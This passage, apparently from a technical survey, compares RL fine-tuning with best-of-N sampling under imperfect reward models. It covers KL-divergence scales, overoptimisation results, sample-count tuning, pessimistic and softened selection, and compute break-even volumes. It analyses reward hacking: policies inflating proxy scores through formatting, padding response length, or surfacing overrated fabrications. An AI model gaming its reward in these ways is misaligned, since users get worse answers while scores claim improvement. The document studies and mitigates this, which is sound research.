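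It is unclear how much of this carries over to other systems. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and better tuning might have reduced the divergence. The gold model was also the same kind of network as the proxies, and its scores counted as true quality even if they did not match human preferences.

### Divergence that does nothing for the reward

Gao and colleagues' objection to KL as a common scale was that training can change a policy in ways unrelated to reward. The chain rule for KL divergence makes this exact. Let $r$ be the proxy score of a response. Then

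$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(r) \,\|\, \pi_0(r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid r) \,\|\, \pi_0(y \mid r)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the change in the distribution of scores, and the second is the change in how the policy chooses among responses with the same score.

The second term, the wasted divergence, is zero for best-of-N and the tilted policy, because each multiplies the base probabilities by a factor that depends only on the score.

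A network trained by gradient updates has no such guarantee. Suppose a response has ten places where the base policy is equally likely to write "do not" or "don't", and the trained policy always writes "don't". That alone adds $10 \log 2 \approx 6.9$ nats, more than the divergence of best-of-1,000, even if the reward model scores both forms identically. Such changes arise easily because a policy-gradient update can make all the tokens of a high-scoring response more probable, including those that had no effect on the score. With a finite batch of samples, these incidental changes do not fully cancel out.

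An equal-KL plot therefore favours best-of-N. At 5 nats, all of best-of-N's divergence comes from selecting for a higher score, while much of an RL policy's divergence may come from habits that don't raise the score. Gao and colleagues are right that such a plot can't show which method has optimised the proxy more.

### What equal KL still measures

Total KL is relevant to a developer who wants the model to keep its other abilities, because changes unrelated to reward then matter too. By Pinsker's inequality, if a task scores each response between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. *TMS* (2026) uses a version of this bound, looser by a factor of two, to argue that staying close to the base policy limits forgetting. But the bound is weak. At the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 it allows a change of 31 percentage points, and from 2 nats upwards it allows any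 change at all. It also requires the divergence on that task's prompts, which may differ from the divergence on the training prompts.

So only experiments can show whether KL is a good measure of side effects, and their results are mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks with RL and with supervised learning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.71 for language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each combination of model and task had only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic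 Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between KL and forgetting for models trained with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several samples for the same prompt.

The direction of the KL divergence also complicates applying these findings to best-of-N. Shenfeld and colleagues measured $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the base policy's responses, whereas RLHF papers usually report $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. For best-of-N, the quantile argument behind the usual formula gives $N - 1 - \log N$ for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. At $N = 64$ that is 58.8 nats instead of 3.17, because best-of-64 almost never returns a response from the bottom half of the base policy's range. With normally distributed rewards, the tilted policy has the same divergence in both directions. The result of a comparison at "equal KL" could therefore depend on which direction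 the experimenter chose.

Forgetting is a problem of changed weights in any case. Best-of-N changes none, and a developer can simply turn it off for other tasks.

### Does a KL penalty change the picture?

The main RL runs had no KL penalty, although RLHF systems normally include one. Gao and colleagues tested several penalties in a separate experiment, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, so it had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

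Some researchers in online alignment forums argued that RL is riskier than best-of-N because it ends up much farther from the base policy at the same proxy score. Others objected that the comparison left out the penalty used in practice. The reply, which the published curves support, was that the penalised runs also had a much larger KL than best-of-N at equal proxy reward.

If KL-penalised RL reaches its exact optimum, it reweights responses by score alone, as best-of-N does, so there is no general reason to expect it to exploit the reward model more. But real training may break correlations between proxy score and true quality that selection preserves. Suppose the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy by an average of 3.24 standard deviations and true quality by half as much, 1.62. Training could instead raise the proxy by 3.24 and leave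 true quality unchanged.

The tilted policy reaches that proxy score at a KL divergence of 5.25 nats and gets the full 1.62 of true quality, while the policy that gains no true quality needs 7.0 nats. A KL penalty therefore favours the tilted policy by only 1.75 nats, and it helps only if PPO finds that policy. In Gao and colleagues' runs, PPO was evidently far from the exact optimum.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the main trends with open models and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. When 25% of the preference labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation under PPO but substantially lowered the final gold reward. Stopping training well before the gold reward peaked would have the same effect, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

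Coste and colleagues' KL values for best-of-N and PPO are not comparable, though. They stopped best-of-N at 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. They estimated KL for the PPO runs, some of which passed 150 nats, from half the squared log-probability ratio, which approximates KL only when the policies are close.

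### A repeat with newer models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods again using open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The Qwen and Llama families each supplied one policy and one proxy, and the study tested both policies with both proxies. The gold score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. For RL, the study used RLOO, which compares each sample with the others for the same prompt, and added a small KL penalty. Best-of-N used up to 256 samples.

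The main measure is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match. A share of 0% means the gold reward rose as much as the proxy, and a negative share means it rose more.

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-N at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen, Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama, Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama, Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

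At 4 nats, a smaller share of RL's gain than of best-of-N's was spurious in three of the four pairings. This agrees with the earlier finding that RL needs more KL than best-of-N to overoptimise, but it is weak evidence that RL is safer, because it compares heavy best-of-N selection with RL training that has barely begun. Best-of-N needs about 147 samples to reach 4 nats, whereas RL passes that point almost immediately, and in a pilot run it did so before the first scheduled evaluation. In the Llama–Llama runs, the proxy score had risen by less than 0.25 standard deviations after ten steps.

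By the end of training, the RL policies were between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points. Gold reward had levelled off without collapsing, finishing at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this, but the evidence is weak because an exploratory run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of the main runs. Another possible explanation is that the runs may have ended near the peak of the curve given by Gao and colleagues' RL law. On that curve, the gain stays within about 5% of its maximum between 0.7 and 1.3 times the distance at which it peaks.

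The methods also exploited the proxies differently. In the Qwen–Qwen runs, formatting such as lists and headings accounted for 35% of RL's spurious gain, while best-of-N showed no such effect. Training the Qwen policy against the Llama proxy increased its average response length from 218 to 847 tokens. Best-of-N can only choose among the base policy's own responses, so it has much less room to change formatting or length.

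## How many samples to draw when the reward model is flawed

Best-of-N returns the response with the highest score, so it favours responses that the reward model overrates. A badly overrated response is unlikely to appear in a handful of samples but will probably appear in a few thousand, and best-of-N will then return it. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop sampling, much as they have to decide when to stop training with RL.

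### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose the true quality of a base policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except a fluent fabrication that the policy writes once in a thousand responses. The fabrication's true quality is −2, but the reward model scores it 5, higher than any other response. Best-of-N returns the fabrication whenever it is drawn at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.999^N$.

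| N | Chance of returning the fabrication | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.51 | 2.07 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 3.32 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.35 | −0.07 |

True quality peaks near $N = 80$. At $N = 1{,}000$, it is slightly worse than that of a single unselected response, although the average reward model score is still rising. The N-fold cap on rare outputs no longer helps at that point.

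An ordinary accuracy test would hardly register the flaw. This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs of base responses correctly.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread

Real reward models make errors of every size, so the harm need not come from one freak response. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-N succeeds if the top-scoring correct answer outscores the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above its mean. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, their maximum catches up at about $n^\star$ samples, where

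$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it happens at nearly 3,000. The formula gives only a rough estimate and ignores how common correct answers are, but its sensitivity to the standard deviation suggests that theory alone is unlikely to be enough to set $N$.

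Results at small $N$ are also a poor guide to results at large $N$. Going from one sample to two helps whenever a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but the outcome at large $N$ depends only on the extreme scores. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to each problem's scores, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct answers and computes $n^\star$ from the fit. The rule will fail on problems where wrong answers score higher on average, because it will treat the wrong answers as the correct ones.

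### Coverage and reward model error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward any method can get from a flawed reward model. They measure a method by its regret, which is the expected true reward of some good comparison policy $\pi^\star$ minus that of the method. Their bounds depend on two quantities for each prompt:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\Big[\big(\hat r(x, y) - r^\star(x, y)\big)^2\Big]$$

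Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $r^\star$ is the true reward. $C$ describes coverage, which is how much probability the base policy gives to good responses, and a smaller $C$ means better coverage. If good responses make up 5% of the base policy's output and $\pi^\star$ is the base policy restricted to them, then $C = 20$. The error $\varepsilon$ is an average over the base policy's responses, so the reward model's score for a rare response can be badly wrong without raising $\varepsilon$ much.

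For true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and once $N$ is somewhat larger than $C$, best-of-N satisfies the following bound, up to a constant factor:

$$\text{regret} \lesssim R_{\max}\, \frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\, \varepsilon$$

The part that shrinks with $N$ reflects the risk that none of the samples is good. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a similar count of the samples needed. If good responses have base probability $\gamma$, then $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ samples contain at least one with probability $1 - \delta$. For $\gamma = 5\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, that is 93 samples. In the earlier example, 93 samples would include the fabrication 9% of the time.

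The part that grows with $N$ comes from the N-fold cap. This cap limits the average squared scoring error of the returned responses to $N\varepsilon^2$, so their average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

Balancing the two parts gives $N$ proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ and regret proportional to $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms and $R_{\max}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that every method has regret of at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on some problems. Cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 1,000 cuts this lower bound by the same factor, but cuts best-of-N's guarantee by a factor of only 100. A tighter analysis of best-of-N would not close this gap, because for every $N$ there are problems on which it does about as badly as its guarantee allows.

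The floor also applies to RL, because it holds for any amount of computation and RL against the same reward model gets no other information about true quality.

### Capping the weight of high scores

Best-of-N falls short because $N$ does two jobs. A larger $N$ finds better responses, but it also gives scoring errors more influence. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, has a separate setting $\eta$ for the second job. It gives each response the weight

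$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x, y) - \lambda}{\eta}\right\}$$

and works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses, score them and find the $\lambda$ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
2. Go through the responses in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one more draw from the base policy if none passes.

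The largest possible weight is about $R_{\max}/\eta$ when $\eta$ is small, and it doesn't grow with $N$. If the largest weight is 50, a response with base probability 0.001 has a final probability of at most about 5%, whether the developer draws a hundred samples or a million. With the right $\eta$, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

These weights solve an RL problem whose penalty is the chi-squared divergence, $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2]$, instead of KL. Because it squares the probability ratio, this divergence penalizes boosting a rare response by a large factor far more heavily than KL does. Huang and colleagues note that sometimes no choice of $\beta$ gets the tilted policy to the floor. Their argument against best-of-N therefore doesn't support standard RLHF, which targets the tilted policy.

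The experiments used 20,000 sampled responses per prompt on GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH (harder mathematics). The table below shows the percentage change in accuracy with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the base policy. Each cell gives the result for best-of-8,192, then for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
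|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 did worse than the base policy. The pessimistic method has the higher average in eight of the twelve cells, but the margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points elsewhere, so many of the differences could be noise. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best $\eta$ for it but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller $N$ might have closed much of the gap.

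Huang and colleagues suspect the small differences have to do with the tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Best-of-N has a much better guarantee in that case, and a well-chosen $N$ brings it within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

Worst-case guarantees may also require more caution than is necessary with real reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a different form of pessimism to best-of-N without changing the reward model, and tries to benefit when the model's errors are milder than the worst case.

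### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-N looks suboptimal only because of what the earlier analysis measured. Block also co-wrote that earlier analysis. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a "true reward" may not mean much. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-N ignores that scale.

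They judge methods by their true win rate against the base policy. For the reward model's error they use $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the share of pairs of base responses that the reward model and the true reward rank differently, and for coverage they use

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - M\right\}\right]$$

This is the total amount by which $\pi^\star$'s probabilities exceed $M$ times the base policy's. A policy that never raises a response's probability more than $M$-fold cannot reproduce that excess.

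The shortfall of best-of-N in win rate is then at most about $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N$, ignoring logarithms. Sriraman and Block prove that for every method there are problems on which its shortfall is at least about the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M$ over $M$. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ comes within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound, so no other method can do much better in the worst case.

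Even with a perfect reward model, any method that samples from the base policy and scores the results needs roughly $M$ samples to compete with a policy that makes some responses $M$ times as likely as the base policy does, and best-of-N needs about that many. This lower bound does not cover RL, which changes the policy being sampled.

Overoptimisation still occurs under win rate. In the fabrication example, best-of-64 beats the base policy 92% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so only 38% of the time. Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ responses, keeping the top $N/M$ (rounded up) and returning one of those at random. This is a quantilizer run on a finite sample. Its shortfall is at most about $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M + 1/N$, so extra samples never worsen the guarantee. With $M = 64$ and $N = 1{,}000$, it picks from the top 16 responses and returns the fabrication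 about 6% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. The developer still has to choose $M$, and overoptimisation returns if $M$ is too large.

Win rate and expected reward disagree when a few responses carry most of the value or the harm. Under win rate, a response that leaks a user's password counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy response. Replacing a response that is better than 99.9% of what the base policy writes with the very best one adds at most 0.1 percentage points of win rate, even if the best one is far more valuable. The worst cases for best-of-N under expected reward rely on such rare, valuable responses. Win rate is a sensible measure of everyday chat quality, but expected reward is better where rare disasters or successes matter most.

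A method that is optimal for one objective can do badly on the other. For any chosen factor, Sriraman and Block construct a problem on which the pessimistic method's shortfall in win rate is larger than the quantilizer's by that factor. They also show that a small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ guarantees nothing about expected reward.

Published benchmarks often measure win rate against a strong outside model such as GPT-4, which can loosen the bound. If the opponent is at most $L$ times as likely as the base policy to write any given response, the error part of the bound grows by a factor of $L$. A much stronger model writes many responses that the base policy almost never would, so $L$ could be enormous and the bound too loose to be useful.

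### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N is another way to limit the influence of the top score. It picks among the $N$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. At a temperature near zero it becomes plain best-of-N, and at a very high temperature it returns a random sample.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its KL divergence from the base policy. For scores between 0 and 1,

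$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-1/\beta}}$$

As $N$ grows, the right-hand side approaches $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds 4 nats, however many samples the developer draws. For plain best-of-N, the bound becomes $\log N$, which is looser than the usual formula.

In the 2025 workshop version of the paper, Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret. Their bound for plain best-of-N doesn't grow with $N$, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. But it depends on the largest scoring error on any response, however rare, so a single fabrication can make the bound useless even at small $N$. Softening replaces this largest error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and it adds a term that rises with the temperature. Soft best-of-N has the better bound when the largest error is far above the average,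 and plain best-of-N has the better bound when there is no scoring error, although a better upper bound doesn't prove better performance.

The experiment in the workshop version gave a similar result. Aminian and colleagues sampled from OLMo-2 1B, an open model, on prompts that probe for harmful answers, and used a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-N got worse at large $N$, and softening reduced the decline.

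Softening can also backfire, as in the fabrication example. With very many samples, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted policy. At $\beta = 1$ this policy returns the fabrication 8% of the time and has an average true quality of 0.75, close to its best at any temperature. At $\beta = 0.5$ it returns the fabrication 75% of the time. Plain best-of-80 reaches an average true quality of 2.09, because it raises the fabrication's probability at most 80-fold, however high the fabrication's score. In this example, then, KL-penalised RL would do worse than a well-tuned best-of-N even if it reached its exact optimum.

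The outcome depends on how extreme the wrong score is. Calibration reduces this dependence by replacing each score with its quantile among the base policy's responses, so the fabricated response scores barely higher than the best ordinary ones. Aminian and colleagues assume calibrated scores throughout the 2026 version.

### The amount of comparison data sets a limit

The reward model's training data also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy built from $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$ nats can gain at most

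$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. ($M$ here is unrelated to the quantilizer's setting.) The limit on data follows from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data carries no information about any others. The best a policy can do is pick the top response among those, and the highest of $2pM$ normal draws lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean.

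Ignoring constants, the gain therefore grows with the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. The divergence of best-of-N is close to $\log N - 1$, so $N$ should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data.

To test how the gain depends on data, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy could reach. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks well for both best-of-N and tilting:

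| Proxy size | Labels | $R^2$, best-of-N | $R^2$, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The noisy labels differed from the clean ones in about a third of comparisons.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, whose fits for the smallest proxy with clean labels had an $R^2$ of 0.57 and 0.80. It is less certain that growth follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ rather than $\log M$. For the same proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well with clean labels ($R^2$ of 0.990) and slightly better with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts and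 not from the number of comparisons.

The similar fits suggest that the data limits both uses of the reward model in much the same way. However, the tilted policy was a reweighting of the 8,192 samples from the base policy, not a model trained with RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real RL run would reach the same peaks.

### Tuning N

$N$ is a hyperparameter, so a fair comparison requires tuning it on held-out prompts, just as developers tune $\beta$ and the stopping time for RL. The tuning has to use human judgements or another measure of true quality, because the proxy score is always highest at the largest $N$. Both methods should then be tested on new prompts. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the same prompts on which they reported it. That is reasonable for studying how peaks grow, but it slightly overstates the performance of both methods, and the comparison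 would be unfair if only one of them had this advantage.

Tuning $N$ takes less compute than tuning RL because one pool of samples is enough to test every $N$, whereas each RL setting needs its own training run. Tuning $N$ also requires few human judgements. When 1,000 responses are put in random order, only about 7.5 on average score higher than all those before them, so judges need to rate only seven or eight responses per prompt to cover every $N$ up to 1,000.

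HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the best $N$ or temperature. A single $N$ for all prompts is still a compromise, because the point at which drawing more samples becomes harmful varies by prompt and is hard to detect for any one prompt.

In a comparison at equal compute, the budget should set only the maximum $N$. If best-of-N does best at 80 samples and the budget allows 1,000, the fair baseline is best-of-80. Using all 1,000 would favor RL because best-of-N would be poorly tuned.

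## Counting inference samples against training compute

Comparing RL and best-of-N at equal compute requires putting RL's one-time training compute and best-of-N's per-query compute on the same scale. This means counting operations and estimating how many queries the model will answer.

### Two approximations

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. When a language model with $P$ parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about $2P$ FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on every activation and every weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, so a training update takes about $6P$ FLOP per token in total. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026)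 and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) both use these figures. The figures exclude the compute for attending to earlier tokens, which is small for answers of a few hundred tokens but not for very long ones.

Generation also takes about $2P$ FLOPs per token, because the model stores its intermediate results for the text so far instead of recomputing them. When it samples many answers to one prompt, it can process the prompt once and reuse the results for every answer.

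### What each method costs

Suppose the policy, the reward model and the value model each have 7 billion parameters. The value model is the network that PPO trains to predict the expected score. Prompts are 200 tokens long and answers are 300. One RL episode is a prompt and a sampled answer, so each step below processes 500 tokens.

| Step in one RL episode | FLOP per parameter per token | Cost (trillion FLOP) |
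|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | 2 | 7 |
| Score it with the reward model | 2 | 7 |
| Run it through the base policy, for the KL penalty | 2 | 7 |
| Update the policy | 6 | 21 |
| Update the value model | 6 | 21 |
| Total | 18 | 63 |

A run of a million episodes therefore takes $6.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP if PPO makes only one pass of updates over each batch of answers.

For each query, best-of-N processes the prompt once (2.8 trillion FLOP), generates $N$ answers (4.2 trillion each) and scores each one (7 trillion), for a total of $2.8 + 11.2N$ trillion FLOP. The RL-trained policy processes the prompt and generates one answer without scoring it, which takes 7 trillion FLOP.

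Compute counts for other RL recipes include fewer terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter per token for GRPO, which has no value model: 2 for generation, 2 for the base policy's pass and 6 for the update. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts only 8, leaving out the base policy's pass as well. Its RL stage ran for 50 steps, each with 1,024 sampled answers averaging 4,200 tokens, and used 12 exaFLOP. The worked example is larger than this run but plausible.

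Both methods need a reward model, so the compute used to train it cancels out unless the developer has to collect new comparisons during RL to keep the reward model accurate on the changing policy. RL's total also includes failed runs and tuning sweeps, which best-of-N would not have needed, and any sampling used to prepare the training data. Setlur and colleagues, for example, sampled from the base model until they had one correct answer to each hard problem, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average if a fraction $p$ succeed. They added this compute to the total for the RL run that used those answers.

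### The break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of queries at which the two methods' total costs meet:

$$Q^* = \frac{\text{cost of RL training}}{\text{cost of a best-of-}N\text{ query} - \text{cost of a query to the RL-trained policy}}$$

In the worked example, best-of-16 uses 182 trillion FLOP per query, 175 trillion more than the RL-trained policy. Dividing $6.3 \times 10^{19}$ by $1.75 \times 10^{14}$ gives 360,000 queries, the volume above which RL uses less total compute.

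| N | Extra cost per query (trillion FLOP) | Break-even volume (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 3.5 million |
| 4 | 41 | 1.6 million |
| 16 | 175 | 360,000 |
| 64 | 713 | 88,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,196 | 5,600 |

The same calculation can be done in dollars. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) spent $29.50 on demonstrations from an expensive model so that a cheaper one could handle most of the work. This cut the cost per task from $0.059 to $0.024, and the savings covered the initial expense after 843 tasks.

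These break-even volumes are sensitive to details of the training recipe. If PPO makes four passes of updates over each batch instead of one, the RL compute triples and so does the break-even volume. Ten full-length tuning runs raise it tenfold. Better engineering can lower it. *sGPO* (2026) reports an RL run on a 7-billion-parameter model that used 22.3 exaFLOP. Sampling from the model beforehand was used to find problems that were too easy or too hard to be useful and to decide how many answers each of the others needed. This reduced the training compute to 7.3 exaFLOP, and the sampling took another 1.6, so the break-even volume would fall by 60%.

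Scoring takes more than half the compute for each best-of-N sample in the worked example, so the size of the reward model also affects the break-even point. With a reward model and value model of 0.7 billion parameters, break-even with best-of-16 moves to about 510,000 queries. If a program can check the answers in both training and deployment, neither method needs a reward model. RL training with GRPO, at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, then takes 44% less compute than in the worked example, the extra compute for best-of-16 falls by 64%, and break-even rises to about 560,000 queries.

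This comparison assumes that RL leaves the length of answers unchanged, which is often false. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, RL nearly quadrupled the average length, so generating one answer took as much compute as generating nearly four from the base policy. Reasoning models, which RL trains to work through a problem at length before answering, are a more extreme case. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compares a reasoning model from Anthropic with the ordinary model it was probably developed from, and finds that the reasoning model makes productive use of about 30 times as many tokens. If RL made answers 30 times longer in the worked example, one RL answer would take about 129 trillion FLOP, compared with 126 trillion for best-of-11 from the base policy. RL would then use more total compute than best-of-11 for any number of queries.

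### Equal total compute at different volumes

For a fixed number of queries, the break-even formula also gives the number of samples that best-of-N can draw per query with the same total compute as RL. The last column shows best-of-N's KL divergence from the base policy, calculated with the usual formula.

| Queries | Samples per query at equal total compute | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,600 | 7.6 |
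| 10,000 | 560 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 6 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0 |

Over 100 million queries, the RL bill comes to only 0.63 trillion FLOP per query, which doesn't pay for a second sample.

So a compute-matched comparison has to state the query volume. The same RL run uses as much compute as best-of-5,600 on a benchmark with 1,000 prompts, but in a popular product it matches only the base policy with no extra samples. The table also shows why equal compute and equal KL are different tests. An RL policy's KL divergence from the base policy doesn't depend on query volume, while the compute-matched best-of-N policy gets closer to the base policy as volume grows.

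The numbers in the second column are upper limits, because a flawed reward model may make a smaller $N$ better.

Developers already apply this reasoning to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. It was pretrained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the optimal amount if only training compute counted. The extra training is worthwhile because a small model uses little compute on each of a very large number of queries. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as building the search for good answers into the weights, which likewise spreads the compute for that search over later use.

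### Three conventions for "equal compute"

Papers use "equal compute" in at least three senses, and each answers a different question.

Equal inference per query gives both policies the same number of samples or tokens for each prompt and ignores training compute. This is the right convention for someone who already has both models and is choosing which to deploy, or for a product with so many users that training compute per query is negligible. With one sample each, it compares RL with the plain base policy, which is how most papers report their headline gains. Nakano and colleagues also considered only inference compute when they chose how many samples each size of WebGPT model should draw. The choice between counting samples and counting tokens matters because a policy with longer answers uses more compute per sample.

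A comparison at equal total compute counts training plus all inference over the model's life. A developer can use it to find which method reaches a given quality with the least compute, but it requires a forecast of query volume. Forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is better to report the break-even volume, where the methods use the same total compute, than to name a single best method.

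Equal compute during research means counting all the compute a project used before publication, including sweeps and failed runs, and giving best-of-N the same amount to use on the test prompts. This tests whether training found anything that the same amount of sampling would have missed. With 500 test prompts, the compute for the single RL run in the worked example is enough for about 11,000 samples per prompt. Research totals are often much larger. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to find out how an RL run should divide its compute between more problems, more answers per problem and more updates. It found that the best number of answers per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off, and that easy and hard problems need different regularisation. Comparing best-of-N with an RL run that ignores such findings would understate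 what RL can do, but a run that uses them benefits from research compute that isn't counted in its own total.

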